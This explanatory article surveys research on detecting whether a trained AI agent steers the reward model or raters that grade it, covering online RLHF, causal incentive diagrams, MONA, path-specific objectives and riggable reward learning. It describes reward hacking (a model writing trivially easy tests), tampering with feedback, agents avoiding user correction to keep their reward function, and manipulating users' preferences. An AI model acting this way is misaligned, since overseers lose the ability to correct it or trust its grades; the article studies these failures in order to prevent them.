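# Detecting Whether a Trained Model Is Steering Its Overseer's Learning

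## What it means for a model to steer the system that grades it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by grading its outputs and adjusting it to make highly graded outputs more likely. For some tasks, the grade comes from a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Most of what people want from a chatbot or a recommender has no such check, so the grade comes from something that can learn. This may be a human rater, a user whose clicks count as approval, a language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network that predicts how much a person would like an answer. The system under training is the agent, and its rule for choosing outputs is its policy. The overseer is whatever evaluates the agent and continues to learn.

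If an overseer keeps learning, the agent's current outputs can affect how the overseer grades later ones, so the agent has some influence over its own future grades. Some of this influence is unavoidable, because a grader that never saw the agent's recent work would soon grade it badly. But it may also reflect a fault in the training, which might come to favour outputs that shift the grader to the agent's advantage. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both the overseer's judgements change after it sees the agent's outputs.

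### The loop

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes three stages. Engineers first train a language model to imitate example answers. They then sample pairs of replies from it, ask people which reply they prefer, and use the choices to fit a reward model R, which gives each reply a score. The fit assumes that a person prefers reply a to reply b with probability σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the last stage, the language model becomes the agent, and the reward model grades it.

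That last stage adjusts the agent by policy gradient. The agent produces a reply, and the training program compares the reply's grade with the average grade for that prompt. The program then changes each of the agent's parameters slightly, making the reply more probable if its grade was above average and less probable if it was below. A penalty keeps the agent from moving far from its starting point. The calculation holds the reward model constant, so no term in the formula covers how the reply will later affect the reward model. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about the standard objective.

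A loop forms only when developers repeat the stages, because in a single pass the reward model stops learning before the policy starts. In online RLHF, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the current policy answers a new prompt twice, a rater picks the better answer, and the comparison is added to a growing dataset. The developers refit the reward model to the whole dataset and train the policy against the refitted model. The changed policy then produces the next pair of answers.

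Developers can choose how often to update the reward model with comparisons from the latest policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several schedules on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. Their offline version collected every comparison from the starting model before any policy training. A periodic version trained afresh after every 400 batches, each time adding comparisons from the latest policy. The online version updated the reward model and then the policy after each batch of 64 prompts. With an extra step that chose the most informative pairs of answers to show the rater, online training needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what offline training reached with 200,000. Even allowing for the simulated raters, that large reduction is a good commercial reason to train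 online. The online version also updates the reward model on each pair of answers before using it to grade that same pair, which matters below.

Many training runs still hold the reward model fixed while the policy trains because this gives the policy a stable objective, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. But the loop remains if the reward model changes before the next run, as it usually does in production. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the pipeline is rarely a single pass and that developers keep revising both preference data and reward models.

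Meta has run a slow loop of this kind in public. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chat model, eight of which Meta released to users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta sampled the new conversations and had annotators rank alternative replies. It trained reward models on the rankings and used those models to train the next version. Meta also selected training data partly with classifiers that predict whether a user will keep chatting or give a thumbs up. The overseer here consisted of annotators, users and reward models, and all of them were learning from conversations that the previous model had helped to write.

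### Why the grader has to keep learning

A reward model is accurate, at best, on the kind of output it was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues make this precise for a reward model that cannot reproduce human preferences everywhere, which in practice is every reward model. Fitting such a model means trading accuracy on some outputs for accuracy on others, and the training data determine the trade-off. Comparisons drawn from the initial policy yield the reward model with the lowest error on that policy's replies. Once the policy has changed, other parameter values would do better on its current replies, and more data from the initial policy cannot close the gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point, that good predictions on the old distribution of answers do not guarantee good predictions on the distribution that optimisation produces.

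The policy moves towards high scores rather than at random, and some of those scores are high by mistake. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a step that raises the agent's reward also raises the reward model's training loss. One condition is that optimisation is already exposing the reward model's errors, so the proof derives a consequence of over-optimisation and is not independent evidence that over-optimisation happens.

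A Meta reward model trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch, but on only 55.8% to 57.5% in the next three batches, where chance would give 50%. Each retrained successor scored above 72% on its own newest batch. Users and topics can also change between batches, so changes in the chat model may not explain the whole drop. A failed release gives a clearer warning. According to the reward model for user traffic, Meta's twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

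The obvious remedy is to update the grader with fresh expert judgements during training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories for a grader of similar strength, and paused at intervals to correct the grader using an expert's judgements. The grader's agreement with the expert fell as training went on. Rewriting the grader's instructions using new expert comments generally did not restore agreement to its starting level, and this method recovered at most 35% of the improvement available from training on the expert's scores directly. Retraining the grader's weights on the expert's full written assessments recovered all of that improvement with about a third of the expert labour. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1, a language model, and human experts may be less consistent.

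Other groups train the policy and the reward model together in ways that need fewer new labels. Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. On a summarisation task, this raised a small model's win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.6%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that takes in information from the policy during training. *Cooper* (2025) describes a method that optimises both models at once to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a grader's errors. Wang and colleagues rely least on outside help. Their reward model scores a group of fresh replies, compares each score with its own estimate of the average for that prompt, and trains itself to widen the gap between better and worse replies.

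These designs give the agent different amounts of room to steer its grader. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the agent's stories determine what the expert looks at, but the expert's opinion of them comes from outside the loop. In Wang and colleagues' method, only the prompts come from outside once training has begun, so there is no independent judge to correct an error that the agent's replies reinforce.

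Sometimes the evaluator that learns does not set the reward. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent alongside a critic that writes advice on its attempts, because a frozen critic's advice grows less useful as the agent's mistakes change. A separate reward model still assigns the scores. On a search benchmark, a four-billion-parameter agent trained with this critic scored 47.25, against 33.25 for the same model after standard reinforcement learning. The standard training used no critic, so the gap reflects the advice itself as well as the critic's learning. The agent and the evaluator can also be one network. Moonshot's Kimi K2 acts as its own critic on tasks without a checkable answer. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a single set of added weights both to write programs and to compare and repair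 them. The share of training problems solved went up, but the rate on an unseen benchmark fell from 79.6% to 77.4%. They ran each condition only once, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Influence, incentive and steering

All these systems show influence, which is any causal effect of the agent's outputs on the overseer's parameters or beliefs, whether or not the agent gains by it. Two terms from the study of causation make this more precise. An intervention sets something by hand to see what follows, as when an engineer chooses a batch of outputs and trains the overseer on it. A counterfactual is what would have happened if some part of the actual past had been different, such as where this overseer would have ended up without the outputs the agent produced, with everything else the same.

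One way to measure an agent's influence on its grader is to freeze the agent, as Wang and colleagues did, and let the reward model keep learning from its replies. Their reward model averaged 76.5 over six benchmarks, compared with 77.3 when the agent was learning too. The agent's training had slightly improved its grader, so influence alone is not a sign of trouble.

An agent has an incentive to influence its overseer if its outputs can change the overseer in a way that would raise its reward. This depends on the training setup, so we can often tell whether the incentive exists before the agent has done anything. In Batjargal and Tomuro's setup, the reward came from running the programs against unit tests, so a more lenient judge would not have raised the agent's reward. The agent had a lot of influence on the judge, which learned from the agent's programs, but no incentive to corrupt the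 judge's verdicts.

Steering is influence on the overseer that occurs because it raises the agent's later reward. The agent doesn't need to have plans or know that an overseer exists. It would be enough for training to have reinforced certain outputs because of their effect on later grades. Influence is not steering if the agent would have learned the same behaviour even if changes in the overseer had never affected its reward. Steering need not be harmful. For example, an agent is steering if it shows its working clearly because graders who see clear working learn to recognise correct answers.

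### An illustration in numbers

A made-up example shows how the three notions differ. The overseer places a weight w on some trait of an answer, such as warmth of tone, and starts at w = 1. An output with an amount x of the trait changes the weight to w′ = 1 + 0.5x. The agent's reward is w′x − x², the updated weight times the amount of the trait, minus a penalty for supplying it. The overseer grades the output after the update, as in the online method of Asghari and colleagues. With no output, the weight stays at 1.

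A myopic agent treats w′ as given, as an ordinary policy gradient does. For any fixed w′, its best choice is x = w′/2. When the weight is 1, it picks x = 1/2, and the overseer learns from that output and arrives at a weight of 5/4. The agent then picks 5/8, and the overseer, relearning from its original starting point, arrives at 21/16. Repeating this process converges to x = 2/3 and w′ = 4/3. An anticipating agent instead includes the overseer's update in its reward before choosing x. It maximises (1 + 0.5x)x − x², or x − 0.5x², which peaks at x = 1 and gives a weight of 3/2.

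| | Amount of trait, x | Final weight, w′ | Movement of the weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Myopic agent | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Anticipating agent | 1 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The anticipating agent moves the overseer by 1/2, but an agent that does not consider the update would still move it by 1/3, so two thirds of the movement would occur without steering. This fraction depends on which agent is used for comparison. An agent trained only against the original weight would stop at x = 1/2 and move the overseer by 1/4, which would make the fraction one half.

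The myopic agent benefits from the overseer's shift even though the shift played no part in its choice, so benefit alone does not distinguish it from the anticipating agent. Its output would have earned 2/9 if the weight had stayed at 1, and the shift doubles this to 4/9. Fixing the weight so that it no longer depends on the output does distinguish the two agents. With the weight fixed at 3/2, the anticipating agent drops from x = 1 to x = 3/4 once it has adapted. With the weight fixed at 4/3, the myopic agent stays at x = 2/3.

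### Three views of what to measure

Real overseers have billions of parameters and no update rule that can be written in one line, so researchers have to approach the question indirectly. One view is that they should look for an incentive to steer, using a causal diagram of the training arrangement. Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey have done much of this work, and Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike have studied the related case of agents that learn their reward function as they act. A second view is that researchers should start with the effect on the overseer. They can retrain it without the agent's outputs and compare the results, or estimate the difference with influence functions, a statistical shortcut that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought into modern machine learning. Micah Carroll and colleagues have pursued a similar question about recommender systems and their users. A third view is that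 researchers should look for a fit between the agent's behaviour and the overseer's next update. This view draws on opponent shaping, the study of agents that act to change what another agent learns. Jakob Foerster and colleagues did the best-known early work in that field.

These research programmes can be combined. For instance, a diagram may show which overseer is worth retraining. Few of their proponents have argued with one another directly, and the differences show mainly when the methods are applied to the same case. In the example above, a diagram would flag both agents, since both gain from a higher weight. Retraining without the output would give 1/3 for the myopic agent and 1/2 for the anticipating one, but neither figure shows how much of the movement was steering. A test of fit could single out the anticipating agent if the tester knew how the overseer updates.

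## The first view: read the incentive from a causal diagram

An incentive to steer the overseer depends on the training set-up, so developers can look for one before the agent produces any output. If no change in the overseer could raise the agent's reward, training gives no extra reward for outputs that change the overseer, however capable the agent becomes. Behavioural tests cannot provide the same assurance, because an agent that does not steer its overseer in testing may simply lack the skill to do so, and a more capable successor may have that skill.

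*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalized this reasoning. The method requires a diagram of which variables affect which, but no numbers. Developers can draw much of the diagram from what they already know about the design of the training run.

### The diagram and the test

The drawing is a causal influence diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. An arrow from one variable to another means the first can directly affect the second. The diagram marks the agent's decisions and its utility, the quantity that training maximises. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

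Take the online version of RLHF described earlier, where the reward model learns from a pair of answers before grading that same pair. The decision D is the agent's answers. An arrow runs from D to C, the rater's comparison of the answers, and another from C to θ′, the reward model's parameters after the update. The old parameters, θ, also have an arrow to θ′. The utility U is the grade, with arrows from D and θ′, since the grade depends both on the answers and on the model that scores them. The agent can therefore affect its grade by two routes:

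- D → U, by giving answers that score well under whatever parameters the reward model has.
- D → C → θ′ → U, by giving answers that change how the reward model scores.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its effect on X, taken alone, makes a difference to its utility. To check this, let the agent make its best decision. Then suppose that X takes the value X_d, which it would have had under some other decision d, while the best decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive is present if

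E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes when it decides.

In the numerical example of the previous section, the best output was x = 1, which moved the overseer's weight to 3/2 and gave a reward of 1/2. If we keep the output at 1 but set the weight to 1, the value it would have had with no output, the reward falls to 1 × 1 − 1² = 0. The change in the weight accounts for the entire difference in reward, so the agent has an incentive to control the weight.

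The test on the graph is simpler. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to utility U. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but an existing path shows only that it is possible. If no path leads from D to X, the decision doesn't affect X, and if no path leads from X to U, X doesn't affect utility. The two expectations are equal in both cases. The researchers also show that whenever a path exists, some set of numerical relationships fits the diagram and produces the incentive.

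In the diagram above, the rater's comparison C and the new parameters θ′ lie on such a path. The old parameters θ do not, because no arrow leads to them from the agent's answers, even though the agent might earn more under a different θ.

If the training program graded each pair before updating the reward model, and credited each answer only with its own grade, no path would run through θ′. Crediting the agent with the sum of its grades over many rounds would restore the path, because the update would affect later grades in that sum.

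Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current state, the current reward and the forecast.

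The MONA paper tests its method on a task in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, helps write its own evaluation. The model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward by passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but it did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but it did much better on the separate tests. This is only indirect evidence about steering, because the test cases are not an overseer that learns, but it does show a case where removing a path from the causal diagram changed what a language model learned.

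A MONA agent still has an incentive to make the overseer's forecast more optimistic, and this is hard to avoid when the overseers are human. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that raters must see an output before they can judge it. Seeing it may affect their preferences or mood, so the path through the rater exists even when the agent acts only once. Giving raters an AI helper that points out flaws, or tools for inspecting the agent's internal workings, may make manipulation harder. But the path remains, and the agent gains a further incentive to mislead the helper or the tools.

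### Feedback tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the test to agents whose reward function can change while they act. It distinguishes the intended reward function, which captures what the user wants, from the implemented one, which determines the reward the agent receives. At each step, the next implemented function can depend on the current one, the intended function, the state of the world and the agent's action.

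Feedback tampering occurs when the agent improperly influences how people train or update the implemented reward function. Whether an influence is improper depends on conditions the user assumes will hold, such as the agent not dodging corrections. Someone has to state these conditions, because the same arrow from the agent's outputs to the reward function represents both honest teaching and tampering.

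The running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds in that area times one parameter, plus the number of rocks times another. The user wants diamonds, but the initial parameters reward rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user sets the parameters to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also step on the parameters' squares to switch them between +1 and −1. A standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

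Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare this agent with four other designs.

| Design | What the agent maximises | Incentive that may remain | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reward from whichever function is in force at each step | To change the function so that it pays more | Sets both parameters to +1; collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for changes | Reward by today's function, expecting later actions to follow later functions | To preserve today's function | Avoids the user; collects rocks |
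| Current function, ignoring changes | Reward by today's function, planning as if it will always apply | None on the function | Does not avoid the user; collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended function, which it infers from the user's feedback | To make the feedback more informative | Visits the user first; collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | The function the user would have produced if a fixed, safe policy had acted | To learn what that function would have been | Predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds; collects them |

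The agent that takes changes to its reward function into account has no reason to make that function more generous, but it does have a reason to stop the user from correcting it. This makes the design a tempting but risky fix, because an agent can steer its overseer by keeping the overseer from learning.

These results assume that the effects left out of the diagrams don't exist. The reward function is assumed to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A reward model on a company's servers comes close to this, but a human overseer does not, because a user whose opinions shift will click, buy and talk differently. Direct learning also treats the user's wishes as fixed. If the agent's outputs can change those wishes, a path runs from the action through the wishes to the reward, and the protection fails. Direct learning also depends on the designer's account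 of how feedback relates to wishes. The usual account assumes that people act roughly rationally on their preferences, and it does not cover feedback that the agent has corrupted.

Direct learning and the counterfactual function are both meant to make the learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues defined this property, which the next section covers.

### Crediting the agent only for permitted effects

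Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, bring several of these designs under one scheme. The developers pick out a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to reward, such as a user's political views or the reward function itself. They then credit the agent only for effects that reach its reward by other routes. The calculation has four steps:

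1. Choose a default action, ā.
2. Work out the value Z_ā that the protected variable Z would have taken under the default action.
3. For each action a that the agent might take, compute the utility U(a, Z_ā), which it would earn if Z had its default value and everything else responded to a.
4. Train the agent to choose the action for which this figure is highest.

An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z_a) instead, with the protected variable responding to the action.

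In the earlier numerical example, let the overseer's weight be the protected variable and let the default be no output. The weight under the default is 1, so an output x earns a credit of x − x², which is highest at x = 1/2. The weight still rises to 5/4, because the overseer keeps learning from the output. If the default is instead the myopic agent's output of 2/3, the default weight is 4/3 and the best output is 2/3. Neither default gives the agent credit for changing the overseer's weight, but the agent's best output depends on which default is used.

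Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to set the default value. Developers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the protected variable tends to change on its own, or hold the variable at its current value. The default value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being assessed, or the causal path returns.

The paper's example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Suppose instead that the person's position is protected, so the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stayed where they are now. The short route then earns nothing, even after a push, so the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, their present position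 changes and the agent takes the short route. The agent responds to the person's position but does not use its own ability to change it.

A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for changing users' preferences or for preserving them. Ward and colleagues observe that penalising the agent for changing users, by contrast, gives it an incentive to keep them as they would have been under the baseline, perhaps by preventing them from developing new interests.

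With a machine overseer, the calculation can be easy, because developers can save a copy of the reward model before it learns from the agent's outputs and grade with that copy. But the copy would grow less accurate as the agent changed, as Meta's reward models did. Training a separate reward model on a trusted policy's outputs has a similar drawback, since it would be most accurate on those outputs and not on the agent's. With either method, developers would likely lose some of the accuracy they wanted from online updating.

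A path-specific objective leaves the arrow from an agent's outputs to its overseers' beliefs in place and removes the credit for what follows from it. This addresses a more basic objection that arises when the overseers are human. In forum discussion of this work, one contributor doubted that anyone could completely cut the link from an agent's data to people's beliefs and still get useful feedback from those people. That seems right, because a rater who learns nothing from an answer has little basis for judging it.

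A commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) defended this way of managing incentives with an example. A site suggests up to five posts, one at a time, and a visitor leaves after declining one. The visitor has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. The chance of clicking on a first panda post is only 40%, but reading it makes the visitor so fond of pandas that they click on every later one. Five panda posts bring two clicks on average, and five cat posts bring just under one. If the developers reward the agent for the clicks expected under the visitor's original tastes, the panda posts are worth only about 0.66 clicks, so the agent shows cats.

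The commenter acknowledged two limits. If every available post changes people's opinions, opinions will change whichever posts the agent picks. The agent also needs an accurate model of each visitor's original tastes. Developers could build one by showing each person a single post, but they would then have much less data.

### From the diagram to a trained agent

All of this depends on having the right diagram, because a missing arrow could hide an incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires known causal relationships, and that diagrams cannot easily express relationships that change over time.

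Armstrong and Gorman describe a less obvious failure. Suppose an agent in a mobile game picks opponents for new players to sell weapons. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace comes to rank the mace above an equally good, cheaper sword. To remove the agent's incentive to change this ranking, the designers have it predict purchases as if the ranking had not changed. But the fight also taught the player how to use a mace. In the agent's data, a higher ranking for the mace and knowledge of how to use it always occur together, so the data don't show which one leads to the purchase. If the agent's model attributes the purchase to knowledge, holding the ranking fixed makes no difference, and the agent keeps choosing opponents with maces.

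Members of the team behind the diagrams replied that an agent can still influence a variable when it has no control incentive over it. They had added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking. The commenter with the panda example proposed protecting the player's knowledge too, but conceded that protecting each additional variable makes the agent worse at its task.

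A reward model is an easier case than a game player, because developers can hold all its parameters fixed at once. A player's beliefs, knowledge and mood overlap, and nobody can reset just one of them to see its effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also note that beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine path-specific effects, although a simulation can.

A causal diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a model where this limitation matters. In the model, an AI adviser earns approval from a user in each round of a session. Reliance is the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice, and a more reliant user gives higher approval.

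In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds reliance immediately lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1. It also raises reliance from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and each round counts for 0.95 as much as the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains add up to 0.097, so the message lowers total approval. In a session of 16 rounds, they add up to 0.102, so it raises total approval. The path from message through reliance to approval is the same in both sessions. Even under the formal definition, there is an incentive in both, because the definition depends only on whether a change in reliance would affect approval, not on the approval lost by sending the message.

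The definition also concerns optimal policies, and training may not produce one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show that the same training objective can produce different agents. In its setting, developers want an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. Even if they grade every answer correctly during training, an honest agent and an agent that predicts what the evaluator will accept can do equally well. The paper proves that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. Similarly, two agents could earn equal reward in training but treat their overseer differently afterwards.

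An agent may steer without a training incentive to do so, or have the incentive and not steer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking but does not guarantee that the policy will avoid it. The agent might, for instance, have learned it in earlier training. Conversely, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes, an incentive that never enters an agent's decision problem has no effect on its behaviour. A diagram with no path from steering to reward is therefore good evidence that this round of training will not reward steering, but weaker evidence that the agent will not steer. A diagram with such a path is even weaker evidence that the agent will steer, because the agent may never have found the strategy or may have found that its drawbacks outweigh the reward.

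An agent with no incentive to change its overseer may still do so by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a variable stable if undirected side effects are unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only when the protected variable is stable. They tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommenders learned to predict clicks, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the best-scoring recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured systems that made their users more predictable. The researchers removed this incentive by computing the scores as if the recommenders had not changed users' preferences.

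Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed what users liked, and accurate recommenders changed it faster because they kept showing people the same topics. A reward model that learns from an agent's outputs could drift in a similar way, and a diagram with no path to the reward model's parameters would not show how far.

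## The first view applied to reward learning: rigging and influencing

When a causal diagram shows a path from the agent's outputs through the overseer to the reward, the outputs may be helping the overseer find out what people already want, or they may be determining what the overseer ends up rewarding. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formalises this distinction for an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it.

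### Asking a parent for career advice

The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each. Its history, h, is the record of these actions and observations. A reward function, R, assigns a number to every complete history. A reward-learning process, ρ, assigns a probability to each candidate reward function given a complete history, written P(R | h, ρ). In online RLHF, the actions would be the agent's answers, the observations would be the raters' verdicts, and ρ would be the procedure that turns verdicts into a reward model.

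In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue. The parent says "banker" or "doctor", and the child accepts the answer as final. The answer "banker" gives the child the reward function R_B, with a reward of 10, and "doctor" gives it R_D, with a reward of only 1, because the example assumes that bankers get rewards more easily. Each parent already has one of the two answers in mind, so there are four possible environments. The child's prior, ξ, is the probability it assigns to each environment before asking.

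A process is unriggable if the agent's policy, π, makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to learn. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the sum

Σ P(h | π, ξ) · e(h), over all complete histories h,

is the same for every policy, and remains so from any point partway through a history. If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable.

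A process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to learning facts about the environment. There must be a rule, η, that links environments to reward functions without reference to what the agent does, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), over all environments μ.

The last factor is the probability of environment μ given the history, so the agent's actions can affect how much it learns but not the facts it is learning about. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because nobody can expect evidence to move their beliefs in a direction they know in advance.

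The child's learning process can have any of these properties, depending on the prior.

| What the child believes before asking | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Half R_B, half R_D | Half R_B, half R_D | Unriggable but influenceable |
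| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | R_B | R_D | Riggable |

If the parents agree on a career, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If they disagree and the child knows what each would say, the child chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask, and it learns nothing from the answer.

In the middle case, no fact can settle the right career in the environment where the mother says banker and the father says doctor. Asking the mother makes the child certain of banker and asking the father makes it certain of doctor, so such a fact would have to make both careers the right one. The child's choice of parent therefore helps to determine its career. This effect disappears from the average only because the opposite disagreement is equally likely.

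The overseer in the earlier numerical example is riggable because its weight ends at 1, 4/3 or 3/2 depending on the agent's output. The myopic agent and the anticipating agent both have this overseer, so riggability, like a control incentive, does not show that an agent is steering.

### Effects that cancel on average

An agent can exploit a learning process that is unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues show this with a chess game. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and normally the agent's reward is 1 if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward when the other side wins. The chance of ending up with the reward function that favours white is one half whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the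 reward functions and then loses.

The same could happen with raters. Suppose half of all raters prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and the agent switches the labels on each pair of answers before the ratings reach the reward model. The expected reward model would stay the same, although the switch would reverse every rater's recorded preference.

Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, translated this framework into the one that Everitt's group used for reward tampering. In a comment there, Ryan Carey suggested a statistical reading, in which a learning process is unriggable if the agent's decision has no average effect on the reward function, and uninfluenceable if it has no effect in any individual case. This reading fits the choice between the two parents, but it needs a qualification when one policy gathers less evidence than another,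 because a child who asks nobody ends up with different beliefs from one who asks, even if the answer was already settled.

The cancelling in the middle case is also fragile. As *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains, it requires the two kinds of disagreement to be exactly equally likely. If the child finds one parent's diary before asking, the two likelihoods will probably become unequal and the process will become riggable. An agent that learns about its raters during training could have the same effect, so a result from early in training may not hold later.

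The 2020 paper proves that, if the set of environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. In the career example, the counterpart could involve a ghost that has a fixed opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear the same answers with the same probabilities, but would now be learning a fact that was already settled. Finding the ghost's diary would do no harm, because it would change what the child expects to hear from both parents equally.

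The substitute reward functions match the originals only in expectation, and they may be strange. For the four original environments, without a ghost, the paper's construction assigns 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D when both parents say banker, which gives a reward of 14.5. When the mother says banker and the father says doctor, it assigns an even mixture of R_B and R_D, which gives 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell these two environments apart, and the average reward is 10, as before. Since the expected reward functions match, the best policies match too. The theorem therefore offers no protection in the chess game, where the agent would still swap and lose on purpose.

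### Accepting a sure loss

Riggable processes have a further problem, which appears if asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whatever it does afterwards. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. Under R_B, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. Under R_D, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father yields 1. Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions. But the child's reward will come from R_B if it asks the mother and from R_D if it asks the father, so it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor and asks the mother.

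Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a loss that is certain under every candidate reward function. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when its candidate functions can be replaced, using a mapping that preserves weighted averages, with ones that make the best policy accept such a loss. A riggable process may not lead to a sure loss with its original reward functions.

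This suggests that one behavioural warning sign is an agent accepting a loss that no candidate version of its overseer would reward. Honest information-gathering can also lose reward, but under an unriggable process the best policy never incurs this kind of loss. Only someone who knows the candidate functions can see the sign, because the child behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed reward function that gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. The paper notes that nobody can deduce from such a function whether the underlying process is riggable.

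The sure loss also depends on how the agent's history is scored. In these proofs, the reward function the agent has learned by the end is applied to its whole history. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that cooks two pizzas and then moves a lever that makes cooking the rewarded task. Its final moves earn no reward themselves and only cause the earlier cooking to be rewarded. In online RLHF, each answer usually keeps the grade it received at the time, so an agent would gain from changing its overseer only through the grades on later answers.

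### The reward function that would have been learned

The counterfactual design from the previous section, in which the agent pursues the reward function that a fixed policy would have led to, can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The paper illustrates this with a reward function written in an envelope. If the agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote there an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the contents itself. If it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a message, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

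In general, the designers choose a default policy π and define

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ), over all complete histories h.

For each environment, this method averages what the original process would have learned from the histories the default policy would have produced. The agent then uses its real observations to infer which environment it is in.

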